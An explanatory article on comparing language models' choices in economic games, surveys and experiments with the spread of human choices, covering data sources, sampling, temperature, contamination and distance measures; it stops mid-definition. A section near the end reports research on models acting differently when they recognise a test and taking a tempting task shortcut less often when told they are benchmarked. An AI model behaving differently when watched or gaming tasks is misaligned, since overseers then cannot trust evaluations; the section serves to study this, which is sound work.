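# Comparing AI decisions with the distribution of human decisions

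## What it means to compare a model's choices with the range of human choices

Psychologists and economists have spent decades recording what people choose in standard decisions, such as how to share money or whether to take a gamble. Researchers now give AI systems the same decisions many times and compare their answers with people's. Most of this work concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A benchmark score measures how often a model is right, or how well it does on average, but many decisions have no right answer. For those decisions, the comparison is more useful because it shows which options the model picks, how much its picks vary, and whether people choose similarly.

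In the dictator game, one of the simplest cases, one player gets 100 points and decides how many to give to a stranger, who has no say. People give about 28 points on average. Bin Tareaf (2026) takes this figure from meta-analysis as the human standard in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. But few givers match that average. Across the 129 papers that Christoph Engel pooled in 2011, about 36% of givers kept everything, 17% split the points evenly and 5% gave everything away. Two hypothetical models could both average 28 points. Model A gives 28 every time, while model B keeps everything in 44% of its answers and splits the points evenly in the other 56%.

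| Points given | People | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 36% | 0% | 44% |
| 50 | 17% | 0% | 56% |
| 100 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Any other amount | 42% | 100% (always 28) | 0% |
| **Average gift** | **28** | **28** | **28** |

Both models match the human average, but a stranger paired with model A can count on 28 points, while a stranger paired with model B gets half or nothing. Suppose the instructions then add that a third person will see the gift. Model A might still give 28 while model B switches to an even split every time, and the averages would then differ too. *A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports that two versions of ChatGPT became markedly more generous when told that somebody would observe their choices.

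### The basic terms

A *decision context* is a single kind of choice, with its options, the information available and the stakes. The 100-point split is one example. A *response distribution* is the share of answers each option receives when researchers put the decision to one model many times, or to many people. The columns of the table are response distributions. The *reference population* is the group of people whose choices the model's choices are compared with. It is always a particular group. The game players in Mei and colleagues' data, for instance, were mostly college and high school students.

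A model has a response distribution because of how it produces text. A *language model* is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, word fragment) given the text so far, and writes by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. The text that a user or developer supplies is the *prompt*, and the probabilities depend on it. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) give the example of "Can you come", after which "home" is likely and "bananas" unlikely. If "eat" replaces "come", "bananas" becomes more likely than "home". Because the program draws at random, the same prompt can lead to an even split on one run and a smaller gift on the next.

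A *base model* is a language model trained only to predict text. *Post-training* is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant that follows instructions. An assistant's *default behaviour* is what it chooses when nobody asks it to imitate anyone. Researchers can change these choices with a *persona prompt*, an instruction to answer as a described person would. Mei and colleagues found that ChatGPT's choices shifted when they suggested that it act as a mathematician or a legislator. A finding about a model therefore needs to state whether it concerns default or persona-prompted behaviour.

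### Three questions inside one score

A comparison with people can measure where the model's typical choice lies among theirs, how much its choices vary, and how they change when the situation changes. A single score for "human-likeness" conflates these, sometimes badly. Mei and colleagues scored ChatGPT by drawing one of its choices and one human choice at random and checking which was more common among people. On that test, a model that always keeps all 100 points would win 64% of the draws and tie the rest, because keeping everything is the most common human choice in Engel's figures. A randomly picked human would do worse, even though the model gives 28 points less than people do on average. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, make the same criticism of the test and add measures of the distance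 between whole distributions.

A "typical" choice can mean the average or the most common one, and these can differ: the average human gift is 28 points, but the most common is zero. When there are only a few options, it is easier to report the share of choices for each. The benchmark *GAIN* (2026) does this for decisions in which a business goal conflicts with an established rule. With no added pressure, people followed the rule in 71.8% of cases and broke it in 10.9%. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and gpt-oss came close, with compliance between 65% and 71%. Gemma 3, Qwen-3 and Phi-4 complied in at most 26% of cases and usually broke the rule. GPT-4.1-mini referred the decision to someone else in 79.8% of cases. Newer models have since replaced these, but the differences between them are a good reason to distrust general claims about what AI chooses.

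Mei and colleagues ran the dictator game 30 times with each chatbot. GPT-4 split the money equally every time. GPT-3.5 varied its gifts, mostly around one peak, whereas the human distribution had several peaks. These results don't necessarily show a difference between AI and people, because the human distribution contains roughly one answer from each of many people, while the model's contains many answers from one system. Mei and colleagues point out that a chatbot's spread may be similar to what one person would show if asked the same question repeatedly. A narrow spread is therefore not odd in itself, but it matters because one model may decide for, or advise, a very large number of people.

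A model can match people's choices in one situation but respond differently when the situation changes. Saxena and colleagues used language models to replay a field experiment in which applicants to a call centre chose between a standard office job and one with different working arrangements, such as working from home, at varying wages. As the wage gap changed, the share of people choosing each job shifted gradually, whereas the language models switched abruptly from one job to the other.

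Bin Tareaf's results for a public goods game show that a good match with people's opening choices is poor evidence of a match over the rest of the game. Four players each receive 20 points in each of ten rounds and decide how much to put into a common pool that benefits everybody. People start by contributing around half of their points and end near 15%. Eight of eleven models were within ten percentage points of the human figure in the first round, but none were in the last. Seven of the eleven ended up contributing more than they had at the start, three stayed level, and one declined as people do. These were small models that ran on a single consumer graphics card, so the counts are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

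A model's choices can shift with changes to the prompt that ought to make no difference. Bin Tareaf tested models in a prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate or to exploit the other. Swapping the order in which the instructions listed the two actions, while keeping the words and payoffs the same, lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. Anyone who had tested that model with only one order would have reported a disposition to cooperate that was partly a reaction to the order.

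### Describing the AI, or using it in place of people

Researchers make these comparisons for two purposes. Some want to describe the AI's own behaviour, because people will rely on its decisions. Others want to use the AI in place of human participants in surveys and experiments, which would save a lot of money and time. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* that a claim about people requires evidence that the model's answers correspond to people's, whereas a match and a mismatch are both informative when researchers are studying the AI's own behaviour.

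GPT-4 always splits the money equally. This result is useful as a description of the model, since anyone who delegates such a decision to it knows what it will do. But the model can't stand in for a sample of people, because its answers would hide everyone who keeps the money. By contrast, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 thousands of short backstories taken from real survey respondents, with details such as age, race and party, and its answers tracked those of the matching groups. This is evidence of what the model had learned about American voters, but almost no evidence of what an assistant would recommend to a user who had supplied no backstory.

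Even when the goal is to simulate people, success in one study does not guarantee success in the next. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) examines the common practice of checking a model against some human data and then trusting it where no human data exist. It discusses a replication of 156 published experiments by Cui and colleagues, in which language models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. The models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had *not* been significant in people. A model that finds an effect nearly everywhere will find most of the real ones, so the 81% is much weaker evidence than it seems. Hullman and colleagues prefer methods that combine the model's answers with a new human sample to correct the bias.

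Comparison is difficult because similar choices can come from different processes. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) finds that the models' decisions are consistent with maximising some measure of value, but that their sensitivity to particular features of the options differs from people's. It warns against treating a model's reaction to a changed price, for example, as evidence of how customers would react. The warning does not apply to predicting how the model itself will shop.

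### A reference is not a target

Comparing a model with people does not imply that it should behave like them. People generally don't want an AI that reproduces human mistakes where a correct answer exists. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish *human-level* performance, being right as often as people are, from *human-like* behaviour, which includes similar errors, doubts and spread of answers. They argue that copying human errors may be counterproductive in mathematics. They consider comparison with the human distribution necessary for judgments about morality, humour or good manners, because no answer key exists for these.

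Benchmark designers often write a single answer key even for questions that people answer differently. Ying and colleagues put questions from nine such benchmarks to 117 people, whose answers agreed with the official label only 69.7% of the time on average. On a task about recognising supportive remarks, agreement was 45%, below the 50% that guessing would give. A model with a perfect score on that task would disagree with most of the human answers, even though the task is meant to test how well it understands people.

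Even when a question has no correct answer, it matters how much people agree. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 2,000 scenarios in which a user asks for advice and there are two possible courses of action. For each scenario, they had ten people choose between the two. When nearly all ten agreed, some of the most capable models still favoured the opposite action in 15–20% of cases. The majority can be wrong, but disagreement with it this often needs an explanation. When the ten split evenly, it is much less clear what a good assistant should do. Taubenfeld and colleagues call their comparison a diagnostic tool, and they do not argue that an assistant should randomize its advice in proportion to public opinion. They worry that an assistant that takes the same side in conversations with millions of users pushes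 all of them the same way on matters that people have not settled.

People may also judge an AI by a different standard than they apply to each other. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 1,153 people in the United Kingdom to rate the social appropriateness of eleven ways to divide £10 in the dictator game. Half read that a person had made the division, and half read that a person had delegated it to a language model. Participants gave lower ratings when the language model made the division, although the most common ratings did not change. So even if a model reproduced human giving exactly, including the selfish choices, people might still think it behaved worse than a human who did the same.

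### Where the approach came from

The general idea predates chatbots. In *Machine behaviour*, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) proposed studying intelligent machines much as biologists study animals, as actors with their own patterns of behaviour in particular environments. Their examples included trading programs, news-ranking algorithms and driverless cars. They complained that the people who studied such systems were mostly the people who built them, and that methods for improving a performance metric are not well suited to observing behaviour. They wanted to use randomised experiments and population statistics, which are standard methods in the social sciences.

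Language models made this far easier because they can read the instructions written for human participants. In 2022, Argyle and colleagues introduced the "silicon sample", a set of simulated respondents built from the backstories of real ones. They used the term *algorithmic fidelity* for how well a model reproduces the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background found in human groups. Their aim was to learn about people. In 2023, Mei and colleagues studied the behaviour of the AI itself, using classic games and choices from tens of thousands of human players.

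A workshop in spring 2025 brought these lines of research together and led to an agenda paper, *AI Behavioral Science* (2026). It treats assessing AI and using AI to study people as separate themes with separate requirements, and adds a third, the interaction between the two. Because one answer from a model is a single draw, the paper recommends measuring the distribution of answers and reporting at least the number of draws, the setting that controls randomness, and the full spread of responses. It also recommends showing how much the result changes when the wording changes. Companies can alter or withdraw a model without notice, so any finding about a commercial system describes that system on the date of the test.

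## Where the human data come from and what they can support

Human data are specific to a time, as tests of commercial models are, and also to a place. They may come from students in an economics class, visitors to a website or a few dozen people in 1946. A model can look typical compared with one of these groups and odd compared with another, so the conclusion depends a lot on which group researchers pick.

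### The main sources

The human players in Mei and colleagues' study came from MobLab, a platform on which teachers run economics experiments in class. Its records cover 88,595 players in 59 countries between 2015 and 2023. The answers are sums of money or choices between actions, so researchers can plot the distribution of responses. Most players contributed only one choice per game, so researchers can't tell from these records how much one person's choices would vary if they repeated a game.

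Opinion polls offer more carefully selected samples. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) introduced OpinionQA, a dataset of 15 polls from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. Each poll has about 100 multiple-choice questions and typically thousands of respondents from across the United States. Weights correct for over- and under-represented groups, and the dataset gives separate distributions for 60 demographic groups. But stating an opinion on a topic such as gun laws isn't a decision with consequences for the respondent.

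Psych-101 is the largest resource here for sequences of choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, assembled it by rewriting 160 psychology experiments as text, and used it to train a model that predicts people's choices. The dataset holds 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people, about 178 each. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) lists memory, learning and decision-making tasks in the dataset, along with "bandit" problems, in which people choose repeatedly between options whose payoffs they have to discover. Because the records keep each person's choices in order, they can show how people react to a loss or a surprise.

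The Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash, collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Because visitors chose to take part, even a sample this large may not represent the populations of their countries.

Researchers can also rebuild published experiments and run models on them. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) does this for twelve well-known studies from 1946 to 2007 on biases in judgment, economic games and social psychology. It compares models' results with the averages and test statistics in the original papers, not with individual answers. This can show whether a model reproduces an effect, but usually not whether its answers are spread out like people's.

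The benchmark's main score measures agreement between humans and the model about whether an effect exists. Let *h* be the probability that the effect is real given the human data, and *m* the same probability given the model's data. In its simplest form, the score is *hm* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *m*), the chance that the effect is real in both groups or in neither. With *h* = 0.99 and *m* = 0.10, the score is about 0.11. If the human evidence is evenly balanced (*h* = 0.5), every model scores 0.5, so an effect that may not exist doesn't favor one model over another.

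Ten models averaged 0.40 on HumanStudy-Bench. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 0.53, with persona prompts that gave a participant's age, gender and education. The human evidence for these effects is very strong, so the models often failed to show effects that people reliably show. GPT-4 did much better in the replication by Cui and colleagues, where it reproduced between 73% and 81% of main effects. The two projects used different studies, models and scoring, and most of the models in HumanStudy-Bench were smaller or cheaper versions, so neither result is a general replication rate.

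The remaining option is to recruit new people to do the same task as the model. This costs more, but the researchers control what both the people and the model see.

### Giving people and models the same task

In a fair comparison, people and models have the same instructions, information, options and incentives. Otherwise, a gap between their decisions may come from differences in the task.

Hoq and Weninger (2026) came fairly close to this in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*. They used data from 522 people recruited through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants. All of them rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, and 244 also saw an AI-generated label such as "Unverified" or "Accurate". Three models received the same headlines and labels with a short description of each participant. Hoq and Weninger then applied the same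 statistical analysis to the human and model responses.

The labels had a small effect on people, explaining about 0.3% of the variation in ratings that other factors didn't explain. The figure was 0.2% for GPT-5.2 and 16.8% for Llama 3.2, a much smaller model. Because the people and models saw the same headlines and labels, this is good evidence that Llama 3.2 overreacts to the labels. The tasks still differed, since people rated a series of headlines and saw invented counts of likes, shares and comments, while the models rated each headline separately from a prompt containing the participant description, the headline and any label.

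Incentives are harder to match. Mei and colleagues could not pay the chatbots, so they asked how the chatbots would behave. A person who gives away $50 of real money has $50 less, but a model loses nothing. In a 1994 dictator game experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, which is included in HumanStudy-Bench, 45 students played for money and 46 played without pay, and the unpaid students offered more. A model that gives more than paid players may therefore be behaving as people do when no real money is at stake.

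One remedy is to compare an unpaid model with unpaid people. MobLab's data suit this comparison because most players did not play for money, although some teachers tied grades to results. But comparing hypothetical choices provides only weak evidence about real ones. Finding out how an AI agent will spend a user's budget requires a test with the user's money at stake.

### Which people the data count

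MobLab's data come from 59 countries, but more than half of the game sessions (8,687 of 15,236) took place in the United States, and 577 took place in China. In HumanStudy-Bench, only one of the twelve original studies recruited people other than students, and it recruited them in a Manhattan park.

Even among students, behaviour varies with place and type of school. In MobLab's market game, buyers and sellers try to agree on trades that benefit both. On average, groups in England captured 72.7% of the possible gains, and groups in Spain captured 86.0%. Community college students captured 69.5%. A model that captured 80% would be above the average for England but below the average for Spain, so its apparent skill would depend on the comparison group.

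For opinions, the World Values Survey allows a much wider comparison, with more than 1,000 respondents in each of 66 countries and regions. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) uses 144 of its questions to test models including GPT-5. The models stated what percentage of answers each option should get. The paper compares these percentages with the human ones using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. It divides this distance by the longest possible move and subtracts the result from 1, so a perfect match scores 1.

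GPT-5 had the highest average across countries, 0.86. DeepSeek-R1 scored about 0.90 for the United States and 0.89 for Chile, but 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar. On a question with four options, a score of 0.90 means moving answers by about 0.3 of a step on average, and 0.79 means moving them about twice as far, by more than 0.6 of a step.

A high score does not show that a model has picked up a country's particular views. Liu, Kaneko and Chu also scored the average human distribution across all countries, and it matched Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia more closely than DeepSeek-R1 did. The model probably matches Chile well largely because Chileans give answers near the world average. DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as the human average did, but matched most countries less well.

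Which population a model resembles depends partly on how the researcher asks. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored only 0.82 for resemblance to Chinese respondents when the questions were in English, and 0.85 when they were in Chinese. The same change of language raised GPT-5's score from 0.83 to 0.86, and an English prompt to answer as a Chinese person raised it to 0.90.

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) also found that models did not match people from their own country better than others. It tested three small models, from the United States, Poland and China, with 63 personas that varied by country, sex, age and education. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, matched Chinese personas worst, at a distance of 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. Retraining the Polish model on the five personas it matched worst cut its mismatch by 16.8%, but its worst matches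 then moved from American personas to elderly Chinese ones.

### Errors in the human answers

Human data from a small sample can be too imprecise for a useful comparison, even when the right people took part. One experiment in HumanStudy-Bench, from Solomon Asch's 1946 work on first impressions, compared 20 people with 26 others. Suppose an experiment of that size finds a difference of 0.5 standard deviations between the two groups. By the approximation that Liu, Shang and colleagues use, the standard error is about 0.30, so the true difference could plausibly be from roughly zero to 1.1. With 2,100 people, the standard error falls to 0.04.

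To allow for chance variation among people, they simulated pairs of repeat experiments from the published effects and sample sizes, and measured how well the results in each pair matched. On their second score, which compares the sizes of effects and is 1 for a perfect match, the pairs averaged 0.93. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.27, so chance variation explains little of its shortfall from 1.

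The problem is worse for individual questions. Taubenfeld and colleagues asked ten people about each advice scenario. If the population is evenly divided on a scenario, a random sample of ten will still split seven to three, or more unevenly, about a third of the time.

Inattentive respondents add answers they don't mean. If every careful reader of a two-option question picks the first option, but one respondent in ten clicks at random, about 5% of the recorded answers will be the second option. A model that always picks the first option would then look too uniform, even though it matches everyone who read the question carefully.

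People also change their minds. In a 2024 study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, about 1,000 Americans answered the same survey questions twice, two weeks apart, and repeated their first answer about 81% of the time. This inconsistency limits, in practice, how well any model can predict an individual's answers. It affects comparisons of whole distributions less, because switches in opposite directions cancel out.

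Online respondents who use AI create a more awkward error, because their answers are counted as human and make human and AI decisions look more alike than they are. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 33–46% of crowd workers used a language model for a text-summarising task. The rate is probably lower for a quick multiple-choice question, where AI saves less typing, but chatbots have become far more common since then. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* describes CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, as reverse Turing tests, in which a machine judges whether the respondent is human. They are a weak defence because a person can pass one and then copy every answer from a chatbot.

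### When the model may have seen the study

Data collected before chatbots avoid that problem, but the study or its results are more likely to be in a model's training data, which is called *contamination*. A contaminated model might reproduce a famous finding because it has learned the finding, and then behave differently in a similar new situation.

One test is to rewrite the materials, as Liu, Shang and colleagues did for two studies with four models. The first was Joshua Knobe's 2003 experiment about a company chairman whose decision has a side effect on the environment. When the side effect was harmful, 82% of people said the chairman had caused it intentionally, compared with 23% when it was helpful. The second was the trust game, in which one player sends money to another, the amount triples on the way, and the recipient decides how much to return.

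Rewording lowered the agreement score slightly, from 0.97 to 0.92 for Knobe's experiment and from 0.35 to 0.32 for the trust game. Replacing names with general descriptions also made little difference. The results therefore don't depend much on exact wording. But a model could still recognise the experiment's structure, because the rewritten versions kept the same quantities and options.

They also asked two models to identify the studies.

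| Study | Model | Runs in which it identified the study | Agreement with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knobe's experiment | DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 0.998 |
| Knobe's experiment | GPT-OSS-120b | 5% | 0.997 |
| Trust game | DeepSeek V3.2 | 95% | 0.293 |
| Trust game | GPT-OSS-120b | 65% | 0.353 |

A model evidently did not need to identify a study to reproduce its results, and identifying the study did not guarantee that it would. I think this is decent evidence against simple recall, but it does not rule out contamination, because a model may have absorbed the pattern of answers without being able to name the source. Exposure also does not necessarily raise the score, because a model that has read a lot of game theory might give the textbook answer where people would not.

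Restricting access to data is a stronger safeguard. Hugging Face, a site for models and datasets, hosts a private test set for Psych-101 that users can open only after giving their contact details and agreeing to conditions. The test set is therefore less likely to end up in training data by accident, though this relies on users not passing the files on.

*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a consumer experiment from 2010 that had never been public. Korean respondents imagined a weekly grocery trip and considered three brands of instant noodles under twelve promotions, such as a coupon or a free gift. They said whether they would buy, which brand and how many packs. The shopping was imaginary for both the people and the AI, so their incentives were better matched than in a comparison with paid players.

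The models did best on brands. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's brand shares were off by 5.5 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for a baseline that ignored the promotions and always repeated the overall human shares. The model can't have memorised these results, although it may well have read about the brands and how shoppers respond to coupons.

The models were much worse at predicting quantities. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 1.47 packs away from the human distribution on average, while the baseline was 0.64 away. The baseline had an advantage because Moon and colleagues built it from the human answers. The models were also answering for shoppers of 2010, whose habits may have differed from those described in more recent text. Using unpublished data rules out the possibility that a model matched people well because it had seen their answers in training, but when the data are also old,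 a poor match may partly reflect changes in people's habits.

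## How to sample a model's choices and measure their distance from human ones

Most people in an experiment make a decision once, but a researcher can have a model make the same decision many times. The resulting distribution depends on *elicitation*, the procedure used to obtain the choices, so two teams can test the same model on the same decision and report different results.

### Asking the same question many times

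The simplest procedure is to send one prompt repeatedly, each time in a new conversation, and count the answers. If the model gives away half the money in 35 of 100 runs, the estimated share for that option is 35%. This method comes closest to what users see, so it suits studies of default behaviour.

The share of runs that produce each choice depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the output is. Before drawing a word, the program raises each candidate's probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the next word settles the decision, and "keep" has a probability of 90% and "share" 10% at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to about 99% and 1%, while raising it to 2 changes them to 75% and 25%. At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the most probable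 word, so repeated runs show which answer is most probable but not how probable the others are.

A low temperature doesn't guarantee uniform answers, because two options may be nearly tied. Probabilities of 55% and 45% at a temperature of 1 become 73% and 27% at 0.2, so the answers still vary considerably. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 five times per question at 0.2. Both models were highly consistent on mathematics problems, but more than half of the questions about predicting the emoji in a tweet got inconsistent answers.

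Some researchers raise the temperature to make a model's answers as varied as people's. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, tried this on nine published experiments about business decisions, such as how much stock to order. Tuning the temperature and related settings of one model, Qwen-32B, cut its distance from the human answers by 12% to 76%, depending on the experiment. But above a temperature of about 1.5, the model often failed to produce usable numbers, even with three attempts at each question, and the comparison left out the failed runs. The best settings also differed between experiments, and finding them required the human answers the model was supposed to predict. A close match after tuning is therefore weak evidence of how the model behaves at its usual settings, or how it would behave in an experiment that nobody has yet run on people.

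Raising the temperature also does little for an option to which the model gives almost no probability. An option with a probability of 0.1% at a temperature of 1 rises only to about 1% at 1.5. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) used a temperature of 1.5 in *Emulate or Estimate?* when they asked post-trained models for opinions on the economy. Measured by shared pairs of adjacent words, the answers were still 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as those of the matching base models.

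### Reading the probabilities directly

When a model must answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter, a researcher can read the probability of each letter instead of sampling answers. One query then gives the whole distribution with no sampling error. "Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?", which introduced the OpinionQA set of Pew poll questions, used this method.

The probability a model gives "A" depends on A's place in the list as well as on what option A offers. For example, a model that puts 70% on the first option regardless of its content will average 50–50 over both orders, the same as a model with no preference between the options. Researchers should therefore vary the order and report the result for each order. The same applies to repeated sampling, as the 58-point swing in Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma showed.

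The letters may also account for only part of the probability. If 40% goes to words that would begin a refusal, rescaling the letters to add up to 100% hides those refusals. If a model reasons before it answers, its letter probabilities may change a lot between the start and the end of the reasoning.

Grief-Albert and colleagues had models answer in free text, as if in an interview, without seeing the options. A second model then sorted each reply into one of the survey's categories. This removes the effect of option order but adds sorting errors. The second model's agreement with an expert was 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

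Refusals also complicate counted answers. Suppose that in 100 runs a model chooses A 45 times, chooses B 15 times and declines 40 times. Dropping the refusals gives a 75–25 preference for A, while counting them as a third answer gives 45–15–40. The first figure shows which option the model favours when it chooses. The second is more useful to someone who plans to delegate the decision, since the model will leave it unmade 40% of the time. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) avoids refusals by studying reward models, which score possible answers during a chatbot's post-training. A reward model scores every option, and a formula can turn the scores into percentages, but these percentages don't show how often any chatbot would choose each option.

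### Asking the model what people would choose

A researcher can also ask the model to state a distribution, for example by estimating what percentage of Americans would pick each answer. Grief-Albert and colleagues call this *estimation* and call answering as an individual respondent *emulation*. They compared the two on 59 four-option Pew questions about the economy, for the American public and six groups within it. The table gives the average total variation distance from the human answers for two of their three pairs of models. This distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for no overlap.

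| Model | Answering as a respondent | Stating percentages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.263 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.213 |
| Olmo-3-32B, base | 0.274 | 0.223 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.185 |

Giving every option 25% would score 0.271. Both post-trained models did much worse than that when they answered as respondents, but better when they stated percentages. Claude Opus 4.6, which was tested only on stating percentages, scored 0.142. A post-trained model can evidently predict the range of human opinion fairly well without showing that range in its own answers.

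A stated distribution is a prediction about people, and it can be accurate even if the model's own choices are very different from theirs. GPT-5's high average on the World Values Survey came from stated percentages, so it is evidence of how well the model could predict each country's answers, not of how it would answer for itself. Asking a model how often *it* would share the money also produces a prediction, which a researcher would need to check against the model's choices in repeated runs.

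### One model resembles one person more than a crowd

Human answers vary for two reasons. One person may answer differently on different occasions, and different people have different tendencies. If *Y* is the answer, such as the size of a gift, its variance splits exactly into these two parts:

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | person)] + Var(E[*Y* | person])

The first term is the average variance of a single person's answers over repeated decisions. The second is the variance of people's personal averages. Suppose half the population always gives 0 points and the other half always gives 50. The total variance is 625, all of it between people. If everyone instead tossed a coin for each decision to choose between 0 and 50, the total would still be 625, but all of it would be within people. A study that collects one answer from each person would record the same even split between 0 and 50 in both cases.

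Repeated runs of one model under one prompt correspond only to the variation in one person's repeated choices, while a human sample also contains differences between people. A narrow spread in the model's choices therefore isn't odd in itself.

The survey in which about 81% of answers stayed the same after two weeks allows a rough estimate of the first term. If a two-option question divides people evenly and the options are coded as 0 and 1, the total variance is 0.25. If 19% of people switch, and each person's two answers are independent draws from a stable tendency, the average within-person variance is half of 0.19, or 0.095, which is 38% of the total. The corresponding standard deviation is 62% of the whole sample's, so a model with that standard deviation on this question would vary about as much as one typical respondent.

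Persona prompts, as in Argyle and colleagues' silicon sample, are meant to add the second term by pooling answers from many profiles. But models tend to get the differences between people wrong. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' study, post-trained models made groups such as Democrats and Republicans about twice as different from each other as they really are, while base models shrank the differences to about 70% of their true size. A pooled set of personas could have the right total variance by accident if it had too much variation between groups and too little within them.

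The form of the profile also matters. In their study of noodle shoppers, Moon and colleagues gave models the same personal details either in sentences or as a list of labelled fields. The average correlation with the human pattern across promotions was 0.72 with sentences and 0.80 with the list. Asking for reasoning before the answer lowered the correlation from 0.76 to 0.72, and prescribing the structure of the reasoning lowered it to 0.69.

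Reasoning had more mixed effects in Zhang, Zhang and Zhao's business experiments. Asking LLaMA-70B to explain its reasoning before answering often brought its average closer to the human one but did little to improve the match in spread. In one stock-ordering task, its mean order rose from 9.2 to 10.0 units when shops paid for stock themselves, and from 7.9 to 9.5 when customers paid in advance. Both changes were towards the human data, but in some other experiments the same instruction made the match worse. No wording is neutral, so researchers should either choose a prompt before they look at the human answers or report every version they tried. Otherwise the published match may be the best of many attempts.

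Pooling several different models is another way to get variation between respondents, but a list of available models isn't a sample from any population. If three models always keep the money and seven always split it, the pool shows a 30–70 distribution that none of the ten produces, and adding three more versions of one model would change the result. Pooling also may not add much variety. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues mapped 106 models by the values their answers expressed, the models clustered near the edge of the human range, and the large commercial ones clustered most tightly.

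### When the model recognises a test

A model's choices in an experiment are a guide to its choices in ordinary use only if it behaves the same way in both. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes how models can behave differently when they notice cues that they are being evaluated. This problem is likely to persist, because larger models seem to be better at recognising tests. It may also become harder to notice. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

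Counting how often a model mentions unprompted that it is being tested can be a misleading measure of how often it notices. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites AISI's comparison of two earlier Claude models. When AISI asked them afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% with Opus 4.5 to 2.3% with Opus 4.6.

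It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, although recognising a test would be expected to make them do better. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially, improving them if the description was correct and worsening them if it was false.

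In a small, quick experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task with a tempting shortcut and, in some runs, added a line saying that the environment was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The line cut the rate of taking the shortcut from 34% to 7% in Claude Fable 5.2, a newer model, but only from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1. peralice calls the findings tentative. They don't necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the added line hinted at what the benchmark measured. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on what they did.

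Even when recognizing a test seems to influence a model's choices, the direction of that influence may be unknown. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, where an automated judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of which way the choices shifted, or how far.

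These results concern safety and cheating, so the effect on an ordinary dictator game could be larger or smaller. A researcher can check by hiding the same decision in everyday work, such as a payroll task in which the model has to divide a bonus. The disguised version better predicts what the model will do for a user, but the openly experimental version may be the fairer comparison with laboratory data, because human participants generally also know that they are in a study.

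### Measuring the distance

Several formulas can summarise how far apart two response distributions are. Suppose people and a model each choose how many of 100 points to give away, from five possible amounts. The last two columns of the table show running totals of the shares, from the top row down.

| Gift | People | Model | People giving this much or less | Model giving this much or less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
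| 0 | 30% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| 25 | 20% | 65% | 50% | 65% |
| 50 | 40% | 35% | 90% | 100% |
| 75 | 5% | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The average gift is 33.75 points in both cases, so a comparison of averages finds no difference at all.

**Total variation distance** is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. With *p* for people's share of an option and *q* for the model's:

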